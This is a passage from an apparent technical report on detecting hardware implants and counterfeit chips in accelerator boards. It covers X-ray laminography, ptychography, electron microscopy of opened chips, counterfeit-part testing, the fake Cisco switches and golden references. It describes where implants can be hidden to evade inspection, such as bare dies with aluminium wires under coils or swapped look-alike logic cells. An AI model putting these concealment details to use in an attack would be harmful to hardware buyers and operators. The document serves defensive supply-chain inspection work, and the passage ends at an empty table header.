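The voxel sizes for the three laminography experiments follow from their distances and detector pixel sizes. All five studies concern manufacturing quality or the recovery of a design, and none includes a deliberately altered trace. There are still few public datasets. *FICS PCB X-ray* (Mehta, True and colleagues, 2022) provides a set of X-ray images for testing inspection software, because no standard set existed. The newer *Cone-Beam Computed Laminography Dataset of a Keyboard Circuit Board* (2025) contains the raw views and scan settings needed to test reconstruction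 methods, but it covers only a 39 by 25 mm piece of a keyboard.

### More layers, closer together

Accelerator boards have several times as many layers as the boards in these experiments, and the layers are closer together. In the 16-layer board from Chicago, neighbouring copper layers are on average 0.16 mm apart. At that spacing and a 45-degree tilt, a trace on the next layer leaves a ghost of 27 per cent instead of 21. At a spacing of 0.1 mm, the ghost reaches 45 per cent, so the ghosts of two neighbouring traces could almost fill a gap. A steeper tilt would help, but the beam would have to pass through more copper. Tilting to 45 degrees already reduces the share of a 100 keV beam that gets through a 104-layer Rubin midplane from 22 to about 12 per cent, again assuming solid copper layers.

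Dense boards also use microvias, tiny laser-drilled holes that often join only two neighbouring layers. An added microvia lacks the long copper wall that makes via C conspicuous. One 0.1 mm wide would span about 12 voxels in the finer scans of Wang and colleagues but only two in Asadi's. Wherever the design leaves room for an added microvia, the inspector would need the smaller voxels, which means a smaller field of view.

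## Implants under components, inside the board and inside packages

An attacker can defeat many of the comparisons described so far by hiding an implant where a legitimate part already blocks the view. These hiding places differ mainly in scale. A chip under a coil may be a millimetre wide, with solder joints that a factory X-ray machine can resolve, while a logic gate inside a processor is about a micrometre across or smaller. Finer instruments cover less area per hour, so an inspector can search a whole board for millimetre-sized implants but only a chosen spot for micrometre-sized ones.

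### Under another part

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) commissioned the research institute IHP to find the points in a production chain where someone could tamper with hardware. For the resulting study, PANDA, IHP's researchers altered a laptop's mainboard to test whether a company could detect the changes optically, for instance when checking a delivery. They hid additional chips under coils and capacitors. According to IHP's *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), the chips were barely noticeable under a microscope or even in X-ray images, because the many metal layers obscured them. Solder points and extra tracks could still reveal them. Bare dies mounted directly on the board and connected with aluminium wires were "almost invisible".

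That last result fits the absorption figures given earlier. By the same noise formula, detecting a copper bond wire 0.025 mm thick at 60 keV takes about 20,000 photons per pixel, while an aluminium wire of the same thickness takes about 7 million. The die absorbs only about as much as 0.005 mm of copper. Differences in how the wire lies in two unaltered coils can easily exceed that, so subtracting a reference image would not reliably reveal the die.

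The page for BSI's *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes* shows an X-ray image of one coil beside an enlargement of the spot where the researchers had implanted a commercial NXP chip. They knew where to zoom in, but an inspector would have to examine every coil on the board.

A related conference paper, *Stealth Attacks on PCBs* (2024), describes dies hidden in parts of a circuit board and under a ball-grid package, with optical and X-ray images. It concludes that such manipulation is feasible and "extremely hard to detect if done thoroughly". The hidden devices did not function, so the experiments demonstrate concealment but not a working attack. A working implant needs connections for power and at least one signal, and IHP found such connections the most revealing. The experiments may therefore somewhat overstate the difficulty of detection in practice,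 except where the connections are aluminium too.

In its announcement, IHP gives no detection rate and does not mention subtracting images of an unaltered board. Subtraction should help reveal soldered implants. At 60 keV, 23 per cent of the X-rays pass through a coil with 1 mm of copper in the beam, and a solder bump 0.05 mm thick beneath the coil removes a fifth of those. This is a strong signal if the coil has no iron core and sits in the same position as in the reference. Laminography can also focus on the gap between the coil and the board. With 0.01 mm voxels and the detector that Wang and colleagues used, the field of view would be about 15 mm wide, enough for a coil and its surroundings.

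The projected-stripe method described earlier can also measure the height difference if a hidden chip lifts the part above it by 0.1 mm. However, solder joints also vary in height, and a chip that fits into an existing gap leaves the height unchanged. The surest check is to unsolder the suspicious part and look underneath, but this takes a skilled technician, and the new solder joints will not match the reference image.

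Ball-grid packages are harder to check than coils because they are wider and more crowded. In an X-ray image taken from above, the solder balls block most of the beam, and the copper wiring of the package and board covers the spaces between them. The inspector can look for missing or misshapen balls and for copper that isn't in the design. An unexpected object under the package may not be an implant, because manufacturers fit small capacitors to the underside of some processor packages. Without a reference image of that exact package version, an inspector could mistake these capacitors for implants.

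### Between the layers of the board

A chip buried in the board, as in Bloomberg's disputed claim, would be large enough for X-rays to resolve. With the 0.008 mm voxels of Wang and colleagues' laminography, a die 1 mm wide and 0.1 mm thick would span about 120 voxels across and 12 in depth. The obstacle is contrast. A buried die stands out less than a die in air because the surrounding fibreglass is largely glass, which also contains silicon. Ghost images of copper from the layers above and below could be stronger than the image of the die.

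The copper traces connected to the chip should be easier to find than its silicon. Software that extracts the board's wiring would find traces that appear to end without a via, pad or component. Designers seldom leave such traces on purpose, except in a few antennas and test structures. If the chip taps an existing line, the extracted layout would also contain a branch missing from the design files. This method works even if the silicon isn't visible, provided the scan separates the layers.

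The factory's photographs of the inner layers, taken before pressing, could show the same unexplained traces even if someone adds the chip later, though they wouldn't show the chip itself. Some factories legitimately embed capacitors or chips in boards, so inspectors have to compare the board with its approved design rather than with a general idea of what a board should contain.

### Inside a substituted package

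An implant inside a chip's package needs no extra solder joints or tracks on the board, because the attacker replaces the whole part with one that contains an extra or different die. To check the bond wires inside for differences, an inspector needs voxels of a few micrometres. Asadi's chip scan, at a detail of 5.6 micrometres, covered 5 to 6 mm. With his usual number of views and range of exposures, such a scan would take half an hour to four hours.

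A slide in the University of Florida's *Lecture 10 IC Reverse Engineering* (2021) shows an extra chip added to a chip card. The three-dimensional X-ray image has a resolution of 0.7 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre), and the electron microscope image beside it has a resolution of 10 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). The X-ray image is fine enough to show a second die and its connections, but much too coarse to show what the die's circuits do.

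Legitimate chips can vary inside in ways that aren't visible from their packages. *One Exploit to Rule them All* (2020) examines microcontrollers that several companies sell as drop-in replacements for one another. The researchers dissolved the packages with hot sulphuric acid, which left the dies intact but the chips unusable. The dies differed widely in size and layout. Parts from the GD32 series contained two dies, a small one for flash memory and a larger one for everything else. The researchers describe this arrangement as unusual for a microcontroller.

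An inspector who found two dies in such a chip might suspect an implant, although the maker had put both there. Finding a second die where the golden reference has only one would be much stronger evidence. But an X-ray scan at this resolution cannot detect an attack that changes only the circuits on one die and keeps the original arrangement of dies and wires.

### On the interposer

The interposer's wires lie in layers about 1 µm thick. Solder microbumps about 25 µm wide and 40 µm apart join the dies to the interposer. The processor lies on top, and larger solder bumps connect the interposer to the rest of the package below.

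In 2025 researchers simulated the X-ray inspection of a package built with CoWoS, the packaging method NVIDIA and AMD use. They modelled a copper power line deliberately narrowed over a few micrometres to make it wear out early. This kind of tampering is sabotage rather than spying, but it tests how well an inspector can see any change at this depth. The simulated scanner had a resolution of 0.97 µm, a field of view of 520 by 130 µm and an exposure time of 10 seconds.

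The researchers made detection easier than it would be in reality by leaving out the large solder bumps under the interposer, the metal wiring inside the processor and all the interposer's wiring layers except the altered one. They also chose a spot near the interposer's edge, where fewer microbumps block the view. Even so, they concluded that such a change can reliably stay hidden, especially under a microbump, and that inspection of the finished package cannot rule it out. The change would also be hard to detect with electrical tests. In one example, it raised the resistance of a short section of power line by 10 per cent, but the voltage lost across the power network rose by only 0.1 per cent on average, because current could take other routes.

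The main difficulty is contrast rather than resolution. A change 5 µm long spans about five pixels, but at 60 keV a wire 1 µm thick removes only 0.15 per cent of the beam, while a tin microbump 25 µm thick removes 11 per cent. A 0.3 µm difference in bump thickness therefore has the same effect on the image as the whole wire.

Slanted views don't easily avoid the bump. The simulated design has four metal layers, each 1 µm thick and separated by 1 µm of insulation, so all the wiring lies within about 8 µm of the bumps. For a wire directly below the centre of a bump, every ray at 45 degrees passes through that bump. A ray through a wire 8 µm deep must tilt by more than 57 degrees to miss the bump, and in many directions it then hits a neighbouring one.

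Scan time is also a problem. An interposer 50 mm square would need about 37,000 fields of the simulated size. One 10-second view of each would take more than four days, and 360 views of each more than four years. The researchers recommend taking high-resolution X-ray images of the interposer before the dies and large bumps cover it. This requires trusting the company that later assembles the package. Alternatively, designers could keep important power lines out of the areas under the microbumps, which would make the finished package easier to inspect. Neither measure helps with accelerators that are already in use.

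### Within the silicon: X-rays from a synchrotron

The wiring inside a chip is too fine to resolve in the shadow images that ordinary X-ray machines make. Ptychography can resolve it without a lens, using a computer to reconstruct the chip's structure from the patterns that scattered X-rays form.

The beam has to be coherent, meaning that its waves stay in step, like those of a laser. When it passes through a small spot on the chip, waves scattered by different wires reinforce each other in some directions and cancel in others, producing a pattern of bright and dark areas on a distant detector. The detector records the waves' brightness but not their timing, so many structures could produce the same pattern. The scanner therefore moves the chip slightly and records another spot that overlaps the first. The structure in the overlap has to match both patterns, and after many such steps the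 software can find one structure that fits them all. Combining views from different angles then makes the result three-dimensional.

Detail in the reconstruction depends on how wide an angle of scattered X-rays the detector collects. Roughly, the smallest detail is

detail = λz / D

where λ is the X-ray wavelength, z the distance from the chip to the detector and D the width of the detector. Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, give a wavelength of 0.21 nm and a distance of about 7 metres for their first experiment, in which they aimed for 13 nm. The formula then requires a detector about 11 cm wide. They tested the method on an Intel Pentium processor with 22 nm technology, but first took off the packaging and cut out a cylinder of silicon 10 µm wide.

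The team developed ptychographic X-ray laminography to scan a whole chip without cutting it up. As in laminography of boards, the chip turns in its own plane while the beam crosses it at a slant. The beam is 61 degrees from the perpendicular, according to USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019). The scanner also moves the chip sideways to cover its area. In one test, the team altered the design file for a layer of wiring, and the discrepancy was immediately obvious when they compared the file with the scan of the real chip.

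The method leaves the wiring intact, but Levi and Aeppli's term "non-destructive" is misleading for an accelerator in use. Their X-rays, at about 6 keV, penetrate only around 30 µm. A die 0.1 mm thick, tilted by 61 degrees, puts over 0.2 mm of silicon in the beam's path. If penetration depth has its usual meaning, the distance over which the beam falls to 37 per cent, only about 0.1 per cent gets through. Inspectors would have to remove the die from its package and probably grind it thinner, and could not then return it to service.

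Levi and Aeppli also write that mapping the complete wiring of an advanced processor takes more than a day, but their own measurements imply far longer. Scanning a square 0.3 mm wide took 30 hours at 500 nm resolution, and scanning an area 0.04 mm wide took 60 hours at 19 nm. At those rates, scanning a die of 800 square millimetres, about as large as accelerator dies get, would take 30 years at the coarser resolution and over 3,000 years at the finer one.

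They expect better X-ray sources and optics eventually to increase the number of useful photons 10,000-fold. Scanning one square centimetre of chip at 250 nm resolution would then take less than 30 hours, and the large die would take up to ten days. A scan at that resolution would show the upper, wider wiring but not individual logic gates.

Resolution has improved since then. USC Viterbi's *Researchers demonstrate 3D x-ray imaging of integrated circuits* (2024) reports a resolution of 4 nm using burst ptychography, which combines many short exposures to reduce the effect of small equipment movements. Electronics360 (2024) adds that the images cover the full 5 µm depth of a chip's circuitry, compared with 10 to 30 nm under a transmission electron microscope. A resolution of 4 nm is fine enough for the wiring of current processors, but it does not by itself increase the area that can be scanned.

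All these experiments used a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces X-rays as magnets bend the path of fast electrons. The Swiss machine that Levi and Aeppli used is one of the 15 brightest coherent X-ray sources yet built. Laboratory instruments are not yet a substitute, because non-destructive methods for imaging chips either require a synchrotron or lack resolution, according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026). To examine wiring this way, verifiers would need to take selected chips to a shared research facility and wait for beam time.

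### Within the silicon: opened chips under an electron microscope

An electron microscope can show individual logic cells without a synchrotron, but the inspector has to destroy the chip. In a 2023 experiment, researchers in Bochum took microscope images of four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm technology, and compared them with the original designs. They removed material chemically and mechanically to expose the lowest layers, which contain the logic cells. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* shows a picture of the 65 nm chip that combines 4,225 microscope images and includes an area with about 571,000 cells.

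The team could not insert trojans into finished chips, so a colleague changed the design files, and the team searched for the differences without knowing where they were. Searching blind makes this a better test than most in this field. The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip, the newest of the four, where a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells.

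The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, or one in 3,000. An analyst can review 500 false alarms by hand, but the same rate on a processor with a billion logic cells would produce over 300,000. Accelerators also use processes several generations newer than 28 nm, so the detection rate may not hold for them.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the Bochum images to find out whether better microscopes would solve the problem. Their software compares the positions of the small vertical connections in each cell and averages many copies of the same cell to suppress noise. It found all of the original changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But the researchers also found pairs of cells that do different jobs and look identical or nearly identical in the images. Most of these pairs are a cell and its logical opposite, such as one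 that passes a signal on and one that inverts it.

An attacker at the factory could swap the cells in such a pair. To show that this matters, Dorschel and colleagues designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open-source processor core, that would give an ordinary program privileges it shouldn't have. The kind of inspection used in Bochum would not detect this backdoor. The high detection rate in the original experiment therefore depended partly on which cells its designer happened to change.

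The cells are indistinguishable only in this set of images. Dorschel and colleagues note that some microscope techniques can reveal differences in doping, the small amounts of added elements that determine how silicon conducts. Producing such images evenly across a whole die would be difficult and expensive. A malicious factory can also use doping to change how a circuit behaves without obviously altering its appearance. The more practical defence is to leave the ambiguous cells out of the design, which the researchers say has little effect on area or performance. The chip's designer has to do this before manufacture.

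Opening a chip destroys it, so the inspected chips cannot be used afterwards. The result is evidence about other chips only if the factory made them all the same way. If an attacker changed the production masks, a single sample may be enough to reveal the change. If one chip in 100 is different, for example because someone swapped parts during shipping, a random sample of ten has less than a 10 per cent chance of including an altered one.

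### How scan time grows as voxels shrink

Each rate below is the area of one scan divided by its duration. The laminography rate assumes 360 one-second views per field, as Liu and colleagues used, and the interposer rate assumes 360 ten-second views.

| Hiding place | Detail to resolve | Instrument and resolution or voxel size | Area and time of one scan | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under a part or between layers | Solder points, traces and dies, about 0.1 mm | Laminography, 10 µm | 15 × 15 mm in 6 minutes | 2,400 mm² |
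| Inside a package | Bond wires, 25 µm | CT, 5.6 µm | About 5.6 × 5.6 mm in 0.5 to 4 hours | 8 to 60 mm² |
| On an interposer | Wires 1 µm thick | Simulated X-ray scan, 0.97 µm | 0.52 × 0.13 mm in 1 hour | 0.07 mm² |
| Wider wiring in a chip | Hundreds of nanometres | Ptychographic laminography, 500 nm | 0.3 × 0.3 mm in 30 hours | 0.003 mm² |
| Fine wiring in a chip | Tens of nanometres | Ptychographic laminography, 19 nm | 0.04 × 0.04 mm in 60 hours | 0.00003 mm² |

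Geometry accounts for part of the decline. If the voxel width shrinks tenfold, the same volume contains 1,000 times as many voxels. The field of view also becomes one-tenth as wide, so the scanner needs 100 times as many fields to cover the same area.

Photon noise adds a further cost. A piece of material as wide as one voxel removes a share μv of the beam. By the noise formula given earlier, detecting it takes k²/(μv)² photons per pixel. Each pixel covers an area v² of the board, so the number of photons needed per unit of area is

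k² / (μ²v⁴)

With the same material, photon energy and X-ray output, a tenfold finer scan therefore takes 10,000 times as long.

The table below shows how data size and scan time grow at finer resolutions for an accelerator module measuring 102 by 170 by 2.4 mm. Data sizes are based on two bytes per voxel. The first time column uses six minutes per field at every resolution. The second uses longer times for the finer scans, on the assumption that six minutes per field at 10 µm collects just enough photons.

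| Voxel width | Voxels | Data | Fields | Time at 6 minutes per field | Time with enough photons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 µm | 42 billion | 83 GB | 74 | 7 hours | 7 hours |
| 1 µm | 42 trillion | 83 TB | 7,350 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 10 nm | 42 billion billion | 83 million TB | 74 million | 840 years | 840 million years |

The last scan would be impractical, and X-rays at the energies used in ptychography could not pass through the board. In small samples, more powerful sources improve on the scaling, and so do lower energies, because fine copper wires absorb and scatter low-energy X-rays much more strongly. The calculation omits field overlap and the time needed to move the board, both of which would lengthen even the 10 µm scan.

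Inspectors can avoid most of this work by zooming in on a few places, as Levi and Aeppli recommend for chips. At 1 µm, a single field 1.5 mm wide would take between six minutes and ten hours under the same two assumptions. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) likewise describes imaging as most suitable for targeted forensic work or a small set of suspect devices. For larger numbers it favours electrical measurements such as power consumption, which are faster but make it hard to separate tampering from ageing and normal variation between chips. An electrical measurement or a coarse scan has to locate the right spot before fine imaging is useful, and both could easily miss a bare die with aluminium wires under a coil.

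## Finding counterfeit parts

To find a counterfeit chip, an inspector has to judge whether the part matches its label. Looking for extra parts on the board won't reveal it, because a counterfeit sits where the design calls for a chip. Military buyers have struggled with this problem for years, and their records show how much images can help detect counterfeits.

### Five kinds of counterfeit

| Type | What it is | Usual physical sign |
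|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used part that someone removed from an old board and sold as new | Scratches, tool marks, bent or refinished legs |
| Remarked | A part with a false part number, grade, maker or date | Sanding marks, a fresh coating, a top and bottom of different colours, a die that doesn't fit the label |
| Cloned | A copy made by someone with no right to the design | Different die, lead frame or bond wires; poor lettering |
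| Overproduced | Surplus that an authorised factory makes and sells behind the brand owner's back | None |
| Out-of-specification | A part that failed its maker's tests but reached the market anyway | Usually none |

The types overlap. A chip taken from a scrapped board is recycled, and it is also remarked if the seller sands off its old date and prints a new one. Some counterfeits can be identified from their markings alone. CALCE (2026), an electronics reliability centre at the University of Maryland, shows a counterfeit Motorola microcontroller marked with a different part number from the authentic one and no country of origin.

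### What the US defence inquiries found

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) identified about 1,800 cases of suspect counterfeits in the US defence supply chain, involving more than a million parts. According to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012), the inquiry covered transactions in 2009 and 2010. More than 650 companies had supplied the parts, and the final buyer often did not know the original source. Parts for one Navy helicopter changed hands five times before they reached the subcontractor that used them. The committee followed well over 100 cases back through the chain and traced more than 70 per cent of the suspect parts to China.

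Companies seldom reported what they found. The Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), through which the government and its suppliers warn each other about bad parts, received 271 reports in those two years, about one for every seven cases the committee later identified.

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, to investigate parts on sale online. For GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), investigators set up a fictitious company, joined two internet trading platforms and bought 16 parts, choosing among the cheapest offers. Seven were obsolete or rare, five had date codes later than the end of production, and four had part numbers that no manufacturer had used. None of the 16 was legitimate. GAO warns that the sample can't be used to estimate how common counterfeits are. Choosing scarce parts at the lowest prices also made illegitimate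 parts more likely.

*Public Law 112–81* (2011) required the Department of Defense to treat used parts as counterfeit if they are sold as new. It also called for rules requiring contractors to report suspect parts to the authorities and GIDEP within 60 days. The Department of Defense (2014) then introduced a contract clause on systems for detecting counterfeits and added further rules in the *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2016).

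Since February 2026, the department, now called the Department of War, has used a revised text, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46*. Under it, contractors buy from the original maker or its authorised suppliers where they can, or from dealers who buy only from those. If a part is out of production and out of stock, they may use suppliers they have vetted themselves, but they are then responsible for its authenticity. They must inspect, test and authenticate any part that comes from another source or that they can't confirm is new. Their detection systems must cover twelve areas, from staff training to obsolete parts, but none of these requirements specifies a particular test or a minimum detection rate.

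Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* for ERAI, a company that collects reports of bad parts from the electronics industry, lists 1,055 suspect counterfeit and nonconforming parts for 2024, the most since 2015 and 25 per cent more than the year before. ERAI had earlier put the 2023 total at 786, which would make the increase 34 per cent, so it may have revised that figure. The total fell in 2025. Programmable logic, analogue, microprocessor and memory chips made up the largest share that year, according to ERAI's *2025 Annual Report*. These totals cover only parts that people notice and choose to report, so they probably include very few overproduced parts.

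### From paperwork to an opened chip

Two standards from SAE International, an engineering standards body, cover how to find counterfeit parts. AS5553 covers how a company buys, tracks and quarantines parts. AS6171 describes the laboratory tests and bases the amount of testing on the risk. Laboratories usually begin with tests that leave the parts intact.

The buyer's cheapest check is to look for documents that trace the parts to their maker and to ask the maker whether the date code is possible. Asking about the date code would have been enough to expose all five GAO purchases with false dates, because the makers confirmed that they had stopped producing or shipping those parts years earlier.

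Inspectors then examine the outside of the parts, usually all of them. They look for misplaced lettering, scratches, uneven legs and differences in colour between top and bottom. Software that reads markings can do some of this on a finished board. In the laboratory, technicians wipe the marking with mineral spirits and alcohol, then use acetone to remove any coating that hides an older marking. Dynasolve, a stronger chemical, can break down coatings that survive acetone. On one of GAO's purchases, it uncovered the remains of another manufacturer's name and part number. Technicians can then use an electron microscope, usually on a sample of two parts, to find fine traces of sanding.

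X-ray fluorescence identifies the metal on a part's legs. A beam of X-rays makes the atoms in the metal emit their own X-rays, at energies that differ by element. In six of GAO's purchases, the test detected no lead in the legs, although the military specification required at least 3 per cent.

Next, laboratories usually take ordinary X-ray images of every part. The operator compares the size and shape of the die, the outline of the lead frame and the layout of the bond wires. Silicon is faint, as calculated earlier, but the glue under a die often contains metal that makes the die's outline visible. CALCE compares X-ray images of a genuine and a counterfeit AD826, an amplifier chip, side by side. A view from above can miss a die stacked under another one. Tom's Hardware's *O.MG USB-C cable CT scan reveals sinister active electronics* describes a second die under the microcontroller of a cable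 built for security testing. The second die was practically invisible in an ordinary X-ray image, but a CT scan revealed it.

Electrical tests check whether the part meets its data sheet, ideally at the limits of its rated speed and temperature. Finally, the laboratory destroys a few parts by opening them with acid or a cutting tool to read the markings on the die under a microscope.

Fewer of these tests are possible once a part is on a board. An inspector can still read the marking and take X-ray images, but can't open the part without ruining the board. Fresh solder also covers the legs and may hide signs of earlier use.

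### How often each test found something

GAO had an independent laboratory, SMT Corp., test 12 of its purchases. It did not send the four parts with invented numbers. Each purchase was a lot, a batch of parts sold under one part number and date code. The results below combine GAO's two sets of purchases:

| Test | Lots tested | Lots that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspection | 12 | 12 |
| Electron microscope | 12 | 10 |
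| Opening the part | 12 | 9 |
| X-ray fluorescence | 12 | 6 |
| Solvents | 6 | 4 |
| Dynasolve | 4 | 3 |
| X-ray image | 12 | 3 |
| Package dimensions | 12 | 1 |
| Solderability | 12 | 1 |

Only three lots looked suspicious in X-ray images, in each case because the lot contained dies of different sizes or kinds. Nine lots passed the X-ray test, but the laboratory found something suspicious in six of them when it opened the parts. Often the dies were similar but had different revision numbers, which are far too small to see in an ordinary X-ray image.

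The perfect score for visual inspection should be read with caution. GAO included no parts known to be genuine, so the results don't show how often the laboratory would have raised a false alarm. The verdict of "suspect counterfeit" also rested partly on the tests in the table. Manufacturers' records gave independent evidence for the five lots with false dates, and visual inspection flagged all five while X-ray images flagged one. The counterfeiters were also selling loose parts to buyers who might barely look at them, and someone preparing a substitute for a closely inspected board would take more care.

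Published figures on how often laboratories or inspectors disagree about the same part are hard to find. The Senate Armed Services Committee found wide differences in companies' testing. Some used aggressive solvents or opened samples, while others accepted parts after a basic functional test.

### Comparing a part with its neighbours

An inspector without a known-good part can compare the parts in a lot with one another. Parts with the same date and lot code should contain the same die, so a mixture suggests that someone collected old chips and gave them a uniform marking. If a share p of the lot contains one kind of die and the rest another, the chance that a random sample of n parts shows no difference is

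pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

If one part in ten is different, a sample of five looks uniform 59 per cent of the time, and a sample of 30 about 4 per cent. But if a counterfeiter buys a single batch of cheaper chips and remarks all of them, the comparison can't detect the fakes, because a sample of any size looks uniform.

A mixed lot isn't proof of fraud. One manufacturer told GAO's laboratory that dies from two production runs in one lot would be "very unusual", so an innocent explanation is still possible.

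The formula also assumes that the buyer picks the sample. L-3 Communications, a defence contractor, bought more than 10,000 counterfeit memory chips after its distributor had tested 18 and found them authentic. The supplier in China had chosen those 18. If half the chips had been fake, a random sample of 18 would have contained only genuine ones about once in 262,000 tries.

A server baseboard with eight accelerator modules carries eight copies of every part on a module, so an inspector can compare their X-ray images and look for one that differs. This could expose a single chip that someone replaced during a repair, but not counterfeit chips from a reel that the factory used for all eight modules. Detecting those requires a reference part of the same revision that the inspector has reason to believe is genuine.

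### The counterfeit Cisco switches

In autumn 2019 a company's network switches stopped working after a software update, and the company learned they were counterfeit. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes how the security firm F-Secure compared two of the counterfeits with a genuine Cisco Catalyst 2960-X. Some differences were visible from outside, such as port numbers printed in bright white instead of grey. Inside, both counterfeits lacked a holographic sticker.

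The first counterfeit had an added circuit on the underside of its processor board. Two of its wires went to the power supply and two to the data lines of a small memory chip. At startup, the security processor reads a program from this memory twice, first to check its signature and then to run it. The added circuit altered the program on the second reading, which let the counterfeit pass Cisco's authenticity checks. Hudson's demonstration implant also changed data on the way out of a memory chip, but this circuit was in equipment that had been sold.

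Inspection of the parts on top of this board found nothing irregular, so a camera above it would have missed the circuit. Optical comparison of the underside should have found it at once. Checking the stored software would not have helped, because the changes happened in working memory after the software loaded. F-Secure copied the main software from the switch and found it identical to Cisco's official version.

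The second counterfeit was more refined. Its makers had redesigned the board and replaced the memory chip with an unknown chip in a different package, with its marking removed by laser. The vias around another chip with an erased marking matched those of the genuine board almost exactly. Janushkevich concludes that the counterfeiters either had Cisco's design files or had spent heavily to reconstruct them from genuine boards.

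F-Secure compared a version 5 genuine switch with counterfeits presented as version 1, so it couldn't tell whether some differences were signs of forgery or just of an older design. For example, both counterfeits had flash chips from a different manufacturer.

F-Secure found no backdoor and was reasonably confident that there was none. Its evidence is stronger for the first switch, where the original data matched the genuine unit's and the changes only bypassed signature checks, because the team could not analyse the data from the unknown chip in the second switch, which appeared to be encrypted.

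### Two USB cables under X-ray

The second comparison began with an old cable that worked at low speeds but failed when staff at Eclypsium, a hardware security company, used it to transfer firmware. The cable supposedly contained a chip from FTDI, which makes USB converters. Eclypsium bought a genuine cable for about $20, X-rayed both and invited readers of *We X-Rayed A Suspicious FTDI USB Cable* to pick out the fake.

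Eclypsium lists nine features found only in the genuine cable, including larger areas of grounded copper, a heat pad under the chip, more solder on the connector's tabs and better-aligned small parts. Eclypsium concludes that spotting a counterfeit isn't necessarily easy, even for someone who knows what to look for. That conclusion is an impression, since the post doesn't count right and wrong guesses.

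The guessing game is also harder than comparison with a golden reference. A reader has to know which features indicate careful engineering, whereas software with an image of the genuine cable would only have to detect that the two layouts differ. Explaining the difference would then be the hard part. Eclypsium suggests that the old cable might come from a factory that once made genuine ones, with a chip that fell short of FTDI's requirements. It might also come from a production run based on stolen designs, or contain an unrelated chip programmed to identify itself as FTDI's. Without matching the silicon to a known source, the company could only speculate. Some of the nine differences, such as the smaller die, might simply reflect the age of the design.

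### Counterfeits that match in every image

Overproduced parts come from the same machines and masks as genuine ones, so no image can distinguish them. Out-of-specification parts may differ only by a flaw too small to see. Remarking can be just as hard to detect on a finished board, because makers often sort identical dies by speed or temperature range and sell them under different part numbers. A slow chip carefully relabeled as the fast version has the right die, lead frame and bond wires.

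Electrical tests can catch many counterfeit parts if they push the part to its rated limits. Eclypsium's cable would have passed a test at low speed. Wear can also reveal recycled parts. For instance, a heavily used flash chip takes longer to erase than a new one.

Power spectrum analysis applies a varying voltage to a chip and compares the frequencies in its response with those from a known-good part. *Power Spectrum Analysis-Based Counterfeit Screening* (Richman, Dempsey and colleagues, 2026) compares a commercial system for this with ordinary laboratory equipment. Two of the five researchers work for the company that makes the system.

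An overproduced part that meets its specification passes all these tests. The brand owner can still identify it if each legitimate chip contains a secret key that the factory can't copy. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the chip uses its key to compute a reply, and the verifier checks the reply. A chip without the key gives the wrong reply, even if it is a perfect physical copy.

Such a check is only as reliable as the device that reports the result. Cisco's switches authenticate their own hardware at startup, and the counterfeits used altered software to bypass this check. The fraud was discovered when an update apparently interfered with the alteration. Querying the chip from separate equipment would be more reliable. A recycled chip would still pass because it has its original key, so the verifier also needs a record of retired chips. The check also doesn't cover the parts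 around the chip, including any implant on its data lines.

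## Where the golden reference comes from and who can trust it

A golden reference cannot reveal an alteration it already contains, so an inspector has to ask at what stage of production the reference was made and who could have changed it since.

### Four sources of a reference

Design files come from the earliest stage of making a board. Engineers draw a schematic, a diagram of which parts connect to which, and turn it into a layout that fixes the position of every part and trace. They then export fabrication files for the factory, usually in Gerber format, with a drawing of each layer. An attacker can alter any of these files. A board built from altered fabrication files doesn't match the layout, and a board built from an altered layout doesn't match the schematic, so the inspector should use the earliest version available.

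*The Threat of Malicious Circuit-Board Alteration* (Russ, 2021) describes how vulnerable boards are to malicious changes. Companies routinely send their board design files to outside firms, though they don't normally do this with source code. Russ advises them to guard design files as carefully as source code and to compare finished boards with the original design.

Design files contain little about how parts look. Harrison and colleagues note that data sheets rarely specify a chip's texture or markings in enough detail for inspection, and that permitted dimensions vary considerably. The files therefore help an inspector find an added part or via, but not a counterfeit chip with the right outline.

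The design files may also be hard to get. *Toward High-Confidence System-Level Tamper Detection using Impedance Sensing* (Mosavirik, Schaumont and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a 2018 IEEE Spectrum article about an inspection system at the University of Florida. Its director, Mark Tehranipoor, claims that the system could have identified the alleged Supermicro chip in seconds to minutes. The system compares boards with their original designs, so he is assuming that the inspector has Supermicro's files. The speed is plausible for surface photographs, but Asadi's CT scan of a six-layer board took 18 hours.

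An inspector who has a known-good board can scan it and the suspect board on the same machine, and can open the known-good board's chips if necessary. But Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024) point out in *Parasitic Circus* that establishing that a board is good requires a trustworthy assembly factory, which many verifiers don't have. A single board also doesn't show how much unaltered boards vary.

An average of many boards does show this variation, but it works like a majority vote. Suppose an implant changes the brightness at one point by Δ, and a share p of the boards in the average carry it. The average shifts by pΔ, which leaves these differences:

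altered board: (1 − p)Δ
clean board: pΔ

If 2 per cent of the boards carry the implant, an altered board shows 98 per cent of the full contrast. If 90 per cent carry it, the clean boards set off the alarm. Near 50 per cent, the boards fall into two groups of similar size, which could look like an ordinary change of supplier. If all the boards carry the implant, none of them differs from the reference.

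Images taken during assembly can show the same board that the inspector later examines. Its solder joints and slightly tilted capacitors should look nearly the same in both sets of images, so the software can use tighter tolerances than when it compares two different boards. Assembly images are therefore well suited to detecting changes made by an operator or repair shop, but they offer no protection against the assembler, who takes them.

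| Reference | What it can reveal | Who can corrupt it | If every board has the same implant |
|---|---|---|---|
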